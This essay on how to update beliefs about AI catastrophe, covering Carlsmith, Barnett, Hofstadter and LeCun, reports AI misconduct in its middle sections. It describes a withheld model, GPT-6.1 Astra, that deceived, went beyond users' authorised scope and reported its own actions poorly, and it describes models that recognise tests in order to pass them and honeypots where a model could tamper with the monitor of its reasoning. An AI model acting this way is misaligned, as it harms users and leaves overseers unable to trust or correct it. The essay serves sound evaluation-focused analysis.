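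Persuasive skill can also do good. Fortune (2025) reports that studies have found chatbots highly persuasive, but says this isn't necessarily dangerous, citing Cornell and MIT researchers who used chatbot conversations to get people to question conspiracy theories. Developers disagree about how seriously to take the danger. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses harmful manipulation at length. Google classes it as misuse, which mostly means people using AI against other people, whereas Hinton fears a system that manipulates people for its own ends.

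### Whether a grasp of human values is good news

Understanding people might also make AI safer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, used to illustrate the danger of AI with machines that carried out a request in a disastrous way. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

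Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, argued that GPT-4 had weakened part of this case. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, begins with what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones much as people would. His premises are that:

- MIRI's researchers expected this to be hard, because human values are complex;
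- GPT-4 does it about as well as an average person, giving sensible answers to ethical questions and doing what users mean rather than what they literally say;
- people can get these judgements simply by asking, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent.

Barnett concludes that one of two hard problems has turned out easier than MIRI thought, so its researchers should be more hopeful. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever expected AI to be unable to understand them.

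Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply, in Barnett's summary, that the argument was never about understanding. Their premises are that:

- any sufficiently capable AI will learn what people want, whatever it wants itself;
- knowing what people want doesn't make a system want the same thing;
- the second of these, giving the system the right aims, is by far the harder part.

Soares wrote that an AI could of course learn about human values from Wikipedia, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Others who share this view add that training corrects a system's false beliefs, because they conflict with reality, but that nothing comparable corrects its preferences. If this is right, a safe system and a dangerous one are about equally likely to give good answers to ethical questions, so the likelihood ratio for such answers is about 1.

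MIRI had drawn the distinction before GPT-4. Its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares AI to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. But the older texts also support Barnett. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. MIRI seems to have expected both difficulties, and GPT-4 was evidence that one of them was smaller than it had thought.

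How much comfort to take from this depends on the difficulty that remains. Suppose there was a 40% chance that developers would fail to specify human values, and that GPT-4 removed it entirely. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens changes as follows:

| Chance of failing to make AI care | Chance of either failure, before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
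| 5% | 43% | 5% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% |

Someone who always thought that getting a machine to care was the easy part should become far more hopeful, while someone with Yudkowsky's views should barely change their mind, even if the two agree completely about what GPT-4 did.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises to new situations, as one would expect of a person. He acknowledges that smarter systems might be harder to align. He also relies on the premise that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, which would let people supervise work they couldn't do themselves. The premise fits formal mathematics, where a simple program can check every step of a proof it could never have found, but there is no such checker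 for whether an adviser is honest.

The playground story can therefore support opposite updates. Hinton would take it as evidence of a better manipulator, and Barnett as evidence of a machine that is easier to instruct. Both effects are real, and which one is larger depends on the system's goals. Someone who doesn't know those goals has little reason to revise their estimate of the second factor much in either direction because of a probe.

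### Evidence from how models behave

Tests that give a model a task, some freedom and an opportunity to misbehave provide direct evidence about the second factor. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

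Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement in ability, especially at handling tasks without human help. Its behaviour had got worse as its ability improved. A tester who tried a joke or an open problem on it might have found it more impressive than its predecessor and seen no sign of what worried OpenAI. In August, the company had slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because of its potential abilities rather than its behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, which is evidence about what the model could do.

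Evidence about how AI will behave can raise the estimated risk more than stronger evidence about whether very capable AI will arrive. Suppose developers would see an abler model behave worse 60% of the time if very capable AI will cause a catastrophe, and 30% of the time if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the probability of catastrophe given arrival from 10% to about 18%. With the probability of arrival still at 50%, the overall risk rises from 5% to about 9%. The probe with a likelihood ratio of 3 for arrival raised it only to 7.5%.

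The real ratio is hard to judge. One model and its predecessor are a very small sample, and the episode is also partly reassuring, because OpenAI found the problem and held the model back. Someone who had assumed that companies would release such a model anyway should lower their second factor. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

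Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon also assesses ability and behaviour separately. Its alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose. Another part, on AI's contribution to AI research, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of that research, although some components are becoming automated. That finding is about how soon very capable AI will arrive, so the report provides evidence on both factors.

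In simulations run in the summer of 2026 on models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) distinguished harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own. Only agentic misalignment is AI risk as this report defines it. The researchers were looking for failures, so their results show what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

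A model with bad aims might behave well in a behavioural test if it notices that it is being tested, a weakness that jokes don't share. Google's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* acknowledges that models increasingly notice this. Such recognition can remove most of the value of good behaviour as evidence while leaving much of the value of bad behaviour. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. A pass is then 3 times as likely from the safe model, and a failure is 7 times as likely from the dangerous one. If the dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does, a pass is only 1.4 times as likely from the safe model, but a failure is still 3.5 times as likely from the dangerous one.

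To make their tests harder to recognize, the Google researchers set what they call honeypots. They give the model ordinary coding tasks in the company's real research software, where it has a chance to tamper with a safeguard, such as the program that monitors its written reasoning. A model that was just doing its job would have no reason to touch the safeguard. An informal prober could borrow this idea, although few outsiders have access to such a realistic setting.

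### Danger without understanding

A system can also be dangerous because it understands too little. The broom in *Fantasia* floods the room without wishing Mickey any harm. In a later comment on his post, Barnett observes that current language models usually don't fail like this, because they follow instructions as the user meant them. But rare failures add up when people rely heavily on a system. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example of a strict standard is fewer than one ridiculous answer in 1,000. A system that met it could still make hundreds of absurd decisions in every million. If identical copies ran power grids or weapons in many places, they might all make the same mistake at once.

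*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes two conditions that could make such mistakes harder to correct. Competitive pressure may weaken safeguards, and dependence on AI may leave people with fewer ways to intervene. Both conditions can arise even if the AI can't explain a joke. A model's failure on a probe is therefore only partly reassuring. It may mean that very capable AI is further away, but it is also a reason to worry about any important job people have already given the model. Still, a system that doesn't understand people would struggle to deceive them or anticipate a shutdown, so people would have a better chance of stopping it before an accident became a catastrophe.

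When a model exceeds its authorised scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, it may have misunderstood the limits or disregarded them. To help tell which, a tester can informally describe the same task to the model in a separate conversation and ask what it would be allowed to do. If it repeatedly gets the limits wrong, clearer instructions may solve the problem. If it states them correctly every time but still exceeds them in practice, misunderstanding is much less likely, and the tester has more reason to suspect disregard.

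## Updates that could have been made in advance

Most people who follow AI expect next year's models to be better than this year's, yet many become more worried about AI risk when they try a better model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this pattern, and admitted to it himself, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), written soon after the release of GPT-4. He argues that anyone who can already predict that a future model will frighten them has a reason to be more frightened now.

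### Today's credence as an average

The argument rests on a basic rule of probability. If some evidence E may or may not turn up, then:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence in catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

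Carlsmith suspects that people often skip this calculation. While the frightening model is still far off, they may just put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Or they may do the calculation but not imagine the model vividly enough, so they give catastrophe only a 20% chance if the model arrives, for an overall risk of 18%. Then they see the model and jump to 50%.

This inconsistency could cost them money. Suppose they agree today that, if the frightening model arrives, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them at that point, so the deal looks good. When the model arrives, they value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

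Christiano's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad is a real example of planning an update in advance. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold, and a win might raise his credence in transformative AI from 25% to 40%. By the averaging rule, if AI doesn't win gold and he learns nothing else, his credence should fall to about 23.7%, because 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% is 25%.

### How far an expected success can raise a credence

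By Bayes' rule, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Since P(E | H) can't be more than 1, a result that someone expected with probability *q* can multiply their credence in H by at most 1/*q*.

| Probability given to the success beforehand (*q*) | Largest possible factor | Highest that a 5% credence can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.11 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |

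If someone was 90% sure of a success, seeing it can therefore multiply their credence in catastrophe by at most about 1.11. The increase is that large only if catastrophe would be impossible without the success. In Carlsmith's example, *q* is 80%, so the largest possible factor is 1.25. The actual rise, from 42% to 50%, is a factor of 1.19.

Carlsmith applies the same limit to everything a person might learn in future. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. This is very demanding for people with extreme views. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. If seeing an impressive new model would raise it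 to 1%, they should have thought there was less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of seeing a model that impressive. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is less than a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

The bound is only an upper limit, and a surprising result may still deserve almost no update.

### Why the direction can be predictable

Carlsmith explains that a rational person can sometimes predict which way they will update, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Someone who is 99% confident that a candidate has won an election should also be 99% confident that tomorrow's newspaper will raise their credence to 100%. They can't rationally move to 100% today, because there is also a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower their credence to zero, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 99%.

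In most situations, people should expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. A sceptic about AI risk should expect to grow calmer over the years, and Carlsmith considers it a warning sign if they keep growing more worried. But he gives an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI.

A traveller in a boat on a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell her so. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%. In a mile, there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and her credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her credence will fall to zero. She should therefore expect to become more worried about dying, even though she thinks she probably won't die.

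Her estimate rises from 8% to 10%, a factor of 1.25, which is the most it can rise when she learns something she thought 80% likely. It rises by the full amount because she is in no danger without a waterfall. If she sees no sign and her estimate jumps to 50%, either she has learned something about the waterfall's size or her earlier figure was wrong.

The waterfall stands for the arrival of very capable AI, and its size for whether that AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who thinks such AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to cause a catastrophe can reasonably expect to worry more each year that AI keeps improving, and to relax only once very capable AI has arrived and proved safe.

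This pattern also depends on how little the traveller can find out early. If she could hear a large waterfall from a mile away, silence would be reassuring. Behavioural tests of models, such as the ones that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, provide some early evidence of this kind. A person who would worry more if such a test found deception must worry at least slightly less if it finds none. Carlsmith remembers someone in 2018 who broke this averaging rule by accepting empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments from principle alone.

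### A 5% estimate and a slow gut

Carlsmith's main example of the mistake comes from his own 2021 report, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. This implied that, when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be 92% confident that humanity would survive them. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

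Carlsmith soon more than doubled his 2021 risk estimate of 5%. Evidence of AI's growing abilities can't account for this increase, since even certainty that advanced AI would arrive by 2070 would have raised the estimate only to about 8%. He allows that he may have seen enough other worrying evidence since then to justify the change, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

He blames part of the error on gut feelings that lagged behind his stated beliefs. He had taken the arguments about AI risk seriously for years without feeling afraid. He had also expected language models to improve fast, so their progress gave him little reason to change his explicit beliefs, but part of him was surprised when he first used one of the new models. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined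 to think he was living in a simulation, although a friend had predicted such agents months earlier and he hadn't doubted the prediction.

Carlsmith's remedy is to ask how he will feel when he sees advanced AI up close, and to move his beliefs most of the way there now. This works only if the later feeling deserves trust. His example of a feeling that doesn't is that of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane and should not adopt that estimate in advance. On AI, he generally trusts his future self, who will have more data. He adds that people can react too little up close. When a machine does what they once feared, their surroundings are still ordinary, so it is easy to decide that this can't be the frightening thing they had in mind. That may be one cause of the AI effect.

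### What Hinton and Hofstadter would have had to expect

The same limits apply to the experts who were alarmed by chatbots in 2022 and 2023. The credences below are invented, but they show what each man must have believed beforehand if his change of mind was consistent.

Suppose PaLM's joke explanations alone raised Hinton's credence in catastrophe from 2% to 10%. He must then have thought there was at most a 20% chance that a model would explain jokes by 2022. That is plausible, because few people expected it so soon. But he had worked on neural networks for fifty years and presumably thought that one of them would explain a joke eventually. If he was 90% sure of that, the success itself could raise his credence that AI will ever cause a catastrophe by at most a ninth, from 2% to about 2.2%. Any further increase has to come from how early the success happened, which leaves people less time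 to prepare.

Hinton's argument that digital copies can pool what they learn doesn't fit the rule so easily. Identical networks could share their connection strengths just as well in 2013 as in 2023, so a perfect reasoner would have taken this into account long before. Hinton seems to have noticed the importance of something he already knew. That is a good reason to change his mind, but his earlier credence had left something out.

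Suppose Hofstadter's credence that machines will become far more intelligent than people within 20 years rose from 5% to 50% in the year after his essay on GPT-3's nonsense answers. He must then have given at most a 10% chance to evidence as strong as what he saw that year. His essay suggests he was less sure than this, since he asked readers not to hold him to his forecast. If he thought there was even a 30% chance that new systems would soon bring him to 50%, his credence should already have been at least 15%.

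The machine successes that surprised Hofstadter all came earlier than he expected. If he had given each of five successes a 20% chance of coming as early as it did, and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 1 in 3,000. Someone with that record should conclude that their forecasts have been too slow, and should move the next one earlier by more than the latest model alone would justify. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people remember milestones that came early more easily than ones that haven't come. A single cause, such as cheaper computing, could also have brought several of them forward at once. And since Hofstadter had apparently voiced similar fears in private for years, his beliefs may have changed less than his public statements did.

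### A test for beliefs that move too much

We can check a person's updates without knowing what the right ones would have been. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone updates correctly, their expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

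If *p* is today's credence and *p*′ is tomorrow's, the average of *p*′ must be *p*. The average of (*p*′ − *p*)² and the average fall from *p*(1 − *p*) to *p*′(1 − *p*′) therefore both equal the average of *p*′² minus *p*². In Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, both are 0.0256.

Now suppose that a researcher records her credence in an AI catastrophe after each of four informal probes:

| Event | Credence | Squared change | *p*(1 − *p*) |
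| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10% | | 0.09 |
| A model explains her joke | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| It fails an easy riddle | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| A newer model proves a theorem | 40% | 0.0625 | 0.24 |
| The newer model botches a simple errand | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Her total movement is 0.165, and her uncertainty has risen by 0.07. She has changed her mind a great deal without becoming more certain, so she seems to be reacting too strongly to each probe.

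But this series is very weak evidence against her. The two quantities have to match only on average, and one person may happen to receive evidence that points in different directions. For someone who starts at 10% and updates correctly, expected movement can't exceed 0.09, however long the series. Since movement can't be negative, the chance of seeing 0.165 or more could still be as high as 0.09/0.165, or about 55%. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single series starting at 10% would need a movement of more than 1.64 before one could reject correct updating with 95% confidence. Each swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so that would take more than 40 swings.

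The test works better on many series together. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 18 researchers like this one. They applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who estimated the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so over-reaction seems to be partly a personal trait.

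The test misses some mistakes. A person who ignores all the evidence passes, because their credence never moves and their uncertainty never falls. A single series of credences also can't show that someone has moved too little. The test measures a tendency to drift back towards 50%, so it suits Carlsmith's pattern, in which people start with a low credence and predictably raise it with every new model. Using the test would require collecting written credences from many AI researchers before and after each major release.

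### Over-reaction to weak evidence

Experiments give more direct evidence of when people update too far. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told participants that two possibilities were equally likely and then gave them one signal of known reliability. If a signal is right with probability *p*, the correct credence in the possibility it favors is *p*. When *p* was below 60%, participants became too confident, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When *p* was above about 67%, they weren't confident enough. Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way to update but not exactly how far, so they treat every signal as closer to moderate strength than it is.

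A signal that is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The joke in the earlier illustration had a ratio of only 1.2 for catastrophe, which is below 1.5 and so in the range where people over-react. But the error is modest. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, people would treat a ratio of 1.2 as about 1.27, which would take a 20% credence to 24% instead of 23%. They would treat a ratio of 9 as only about 5. This bias alone can't explain why anyone would move from 2% to 10% after hearing a joke explained.

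However, the participants knew how reliable their signal was, whereas an expert with a chatbot has to guess. Earlier research by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky suggests how that guess goes wrong. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the letter is, and weight is how far one can trust the writer. People pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is dull but plentiful, such as a 5% advantage in a large sample.

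If Griffin and Tversky are right, a researcher will probably update too much on a brilliant answer to one question, because it is striking, and too little on a small improvement across a thousand benchmark questions, which is dull but provides more evidence. In one of their studies, people predicted how someone they had just met would behave in a series of games, and they were much too sure of their predictions. Many informal probes last about as long as those meetings.

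*The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that participants under-reacted to signals when inferring the present state of something, but over-reacted to the same signals when revising forecasts of future outcomes. A tester might similarly end up not convinced enough that a model understands a joke and too convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe.

None of these experiments involved AI, and experts may do better than the participants. Augenblick and colleagues found smaller errors among people who had more practice at the task. But practice helps most when people find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of feedback on forecasts of human extinction. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002) contrasts weather forecasters, who get immediate feedback and judge the chance of rain realistically, with the physicians,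 lawyers and engineers whom other studies found overconfident.

This research is a problem for Carlsmith's remedy. He advises people to adopt now the fear they expect to feel later, but if that fear will partly be an over-reaction to a striking demonstration, they should adopt only the part that would survive reflection. One way to separate the two is to write down a prediction of what the next model will do and the credence in AI risk one would hold if it did. If the model then behaves as predicted and the person's fear rises well above that figure, the new evidence can hardly explain the difference, because the figure already took it into account. Either the figure was too low or the reaction is too strong, and the person has to go back over the argument to find out which.

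### When an earlier number was simply wrong

The averaging rule describes someone who has a probability for everything they might learn and knows what credence they would hold after learning it. Real people don't have all of these forecasts. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, is told that this is absurd, and changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/*q* bound, she should have been almost certain that she would never make such a change. But she hasn't received any evidence about potatoes, and both answers were just poor attempts to put a number on "very low".

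Credences about AI risk can shift without new evidence. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things will go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems suspiciously specific. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, a conversation with a chatbot could change someone's credence by reminding them of things they already knew.

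Carlsmith thinks being right matters more than being consistent. If a sceptic who put the risk at 0.00002% comes to think that 20% is reasonable, they should say "oops" and move to 20%, rather than settle for a compromise to make their old figure look respectable. The same goes for someone who was sure of catastrophe and sees signs of hope.

If Hinton's or Hofstadter's credence changed by more than the 1/*q* bound allows, the old credence and the new one can't both have been reasonable responses to the evidence, but this doesn't show that the new one is wrong. If the old one was mistaken, the chatbot's answer prompted a correction but supplied little of the evidence for it. The bound is most useful before the next model comes out, when a person can still compare their credence with what they expect to see.

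### Alexander's case against dramatic events

The blogger Scott Alexander takes a similar argument further in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone is undecided between a theory on which such leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades and one on which they do so in 10%. They would put the overall chance at about 21% per decade. Learning that COVID-19 was a leak should raise that estimate to 27.5%, and learning that it wasn't should lower it to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so whether COVID-19 was a leak matters much less than people think.

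He recommends deciding beforehand how often terrible events will happen and preparing for that rate. We then learn little from one that occurs roughly on schedule. By this reasoning, someone who expects a startling new model every few months learns very little about AI risk when another one arrives.

However, Alexander's update is small because of the theories he chose. If the two rates were 50% and 1%, one leak would raise the estimate from about 26% to 49%. A single event should change beliefs more when the theories being considered give it very different probabilities. In 2022, people disagreed strongly about whether a language model could ever explain a new joke, so the first good explanation was stronger evidence than the hundredth.

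Alexander himself accepts that a large update is right when an event seemed almost impossible or exposes a deeper flaw in someone's model of the world. When a language model explained a new joke, a large update was right for someone who had thought such models could only repeat phrases, but not for a researcher who had followed their steady improvement.

He also thinks dramatic events matter for a reason unrelated to evidence. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse there before the accusations against the producer Harvey Weinstein became public. The accusations showed people who wanted to act that others would join them. A startling chatbot could have the same effect on people who were already worried about AI, even if none of them had a good reason to change their credence.

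## What an onlooker learns from an expert's change of mind

In July 2023 the columnist David Brooks saw a newsletter headline about Hofstadter changing his mind on AI risk. He listened to the podcast, phoned Hofstadter, and wrote in *The New York Times* that he still saw chatbots as inanimate tools, but believed this "a lot less fervently than I did last week". He gave Hofstadter's words weight because he thought Hofstadter understood the human mind "as well as anybody".

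Most people hear about informal probes from someone whose judgement they respect. An expert's alarm is evidence, because experts should become alarmed more often when there is something to be alarmed about. But Brooks's readers could also try ChatGPT themselves, and someone who has seen what the expert saw may learn very little from the expert's reaction.

### Counting one fact twice

Let T be the transcript of a probe and R the expert's reaction. Together, they have this likelihood ratio for a hypothesis H:

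P(T, R | H) / P(T, R | not H) = [P(T | H) / P(T | not H)] × [P(R | T, H) / P(R | T, not H)]

The last factor measures what the expert's reaction adds for someone who has already read the transcript. If the expert reacted only to the transcript, the same transcript would produce the same reaction whether H is true or false, so the factor is 1.

In the earlier illustration, a model explains a new joke correctly 90% of the time if it understands jokes and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose an expert is impressed by 80% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones. An onlooker starts with a 20% credence that the model understands jokes. The model then explains the joke correctly and impresses the expert.

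| What the onlooker counts | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The transcript only | 3.0 | 43% |
| The expert's reaction only | 2.4 | 37% |
| Both, correctly | 3.0 | 43% |
| Both, as if they were separate evidence | 7.1 | 64% |

Someone who can't see the transcript should give the expert's reaction some weight, but less than the transcript itself would deserve. Someone who has both the transcript and the reaction and multiplies their likelihood ratios is counting one good explanation twice. News coverage makes repeat counting easy, because the newsletter, the podcast and Brooks's column all covered the same change of mind.

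The expert's reaction does add evidence if the expert knows things the onlooker can't look up. For example, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that several reliable sources had made him virtually certain that AI companies were holding back at least one major result about breaking codes. This was news to most of his readers, although he warned that the details might have been garbled before they reached him. But by his own account, someone who reads the front page already has most of the evidence behind his general alarm about AI. Aaronson (2026) told readers in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that they no longer had to believe in arguments, "but only in the front-page news".

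An expert may also be better at interpreting a transcript that everyone can read. If an onlooker thinks a good answer has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an expert thinks it is 9, the onlooker should move towards the expert's figure. Adopting it entirely would raise a 20% credence to 69%. Multiplying the two figures would raise it to 87%, which is more than either person thinks the answer justifies.

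### Which kind of expertise

Reasoning from a chatbot's answer to a catastrophe draws on several kinds of expertise. People who build neural networks, such as Hinton, can best judge what else might have produced the answer. Cognitive scientists know more about what the same answer would show in a person. Forecasters have practice estimating when things will happen. Hardly anyone has a tested ability to judge whether machines more capable than people would be dangerous.

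Brooks trusted Hofstadter as an expert on minds, and part of what Hofstadter told him drew on that expertise. Hofstadter has long argued that intelligence consists of finding the essence of a situation, mostly through analogy. He told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier, but now did it all the time. The frightening part of his message, however, was a forecast that machines might eclipse humanity within 5 to 20 years, and Hofstadter has often admitted that his record as a forecaster is poor. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

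### Hofstadter's earlier fears

An expert's fear of AI is stronger evidence of danger when it reverses the expert's earlier stance. An onlooker might think that a firm sceptic would become afraid 30% of the time if AI really were dangerous, and 5% of the time if it weren't. The sceptic's conversion would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise a 10% credence that AI is dangerous to 40%. Someone who has been afraid for decades might voice the fear 60% of the time if AI were dangerous and 40% of the time if it weren't. That ratio is only 1.5 and would raise the same credence to about 14%.

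Hofstadter was much closer to the second kind of person, though he had publicly dismissed GPT-3 only about a year earlier and Brooks seems to have taken him for the first kind. He had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program would need emotions and experience of its own to write beautiful music, and he later said he would have staked his life on it. In the 1990s he encountered EMI, a program that composed music in the style of famous composers, and played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play one mazurka by EMI and one by Chopin, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for the real one. He said afterwards that he was "terrified by EMI."

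Hofstadter also organised conferences about the possibility that machines would soon overtake people. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes his 2014 visit to Google in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). He told about 20 of the company's AI researchers that he was "terrified" and that they were rushing ahead blindly, which seemed to mystify them.

The 2023 interview still has some value as evidence, despite Hofstadter's earlier fears. In 2014 he was very sceptical that machines would overtake people soon, and his greatest fear was that a "bag of tricks" might be enough to produce Chopin. By 2023 he thought machines might overtake people within years, a large change in his view of the timing. But he had dreaded that outcome for decades, and the dread accounts for much of the emotion that so impressed Brooks. An onlooker who knew this history would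 still move somewhat towards earlier dates, but wouldn't count his terror as new evidence.

### Experts who saw the same systems and did not move

Mitchell heard all this directly from Hofstadter, shares his interest in analogy, and saw the same language models. She found his worries about superhuman machines much less convincing than he did. She is about as good a comparison case as an onlooker could hope for, yet far fewer people have heard about her lack of alarm than about his terror.

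Yann LeCun is the best-known expert who hasn't changed his mind. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks. LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. He blames the year's incidents of AI agents hacking other systems on badly designed test environments, and says the agents did what people had asked them to do.

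The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers a talk LeCun gave in Seoul on 12 October. He called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that AI improves gradually in one field after another, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI merely replays knowledge people have accumulated. Because he makes an exception for mathematics, the proofs of November 2026 give him little reason to change his mind, though tests in other fields could change it.

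LeCun has a financial interest in some of these claims. His company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", a rival to the language models he considers a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and he was reportedly raising $1 billion for it (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). A founder in his position would probably call the rival technology a dead end whether or not it was one, so the statement has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1. He may well have founded the company because he already believed this, but then the evidence is whatever convinced him, which an onlooker can examine directly.

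Hinton and Bengio had the opposite incentive, since their warnings cast doubt on the value of their own life's work. That makes the warnings more credible, although famous scientists also gain attention by issuing them. LeCun told Forlini that the talk of extinction from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, they are speaking against their commercial interest, which is a reason to take them more seriously. LeCun avoids this conclusion by calling Anthropic's chief executive "deluded".

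The alarmed experts' changes of mind also partly overlap as evidence. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all changed their minds publicly within a few months, after using the same few chatbots. If each change of mind had a likelihood ratio of 2, three independent ones would have a combined ratio of 8, but the combined ratio is closer to 2 if all three men were reacting to the same impressive answers. They gave different reasons, though, such as Hinton's point about digital copies, and an onlooker can assess each reason separately.

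### Surveys that include everyone

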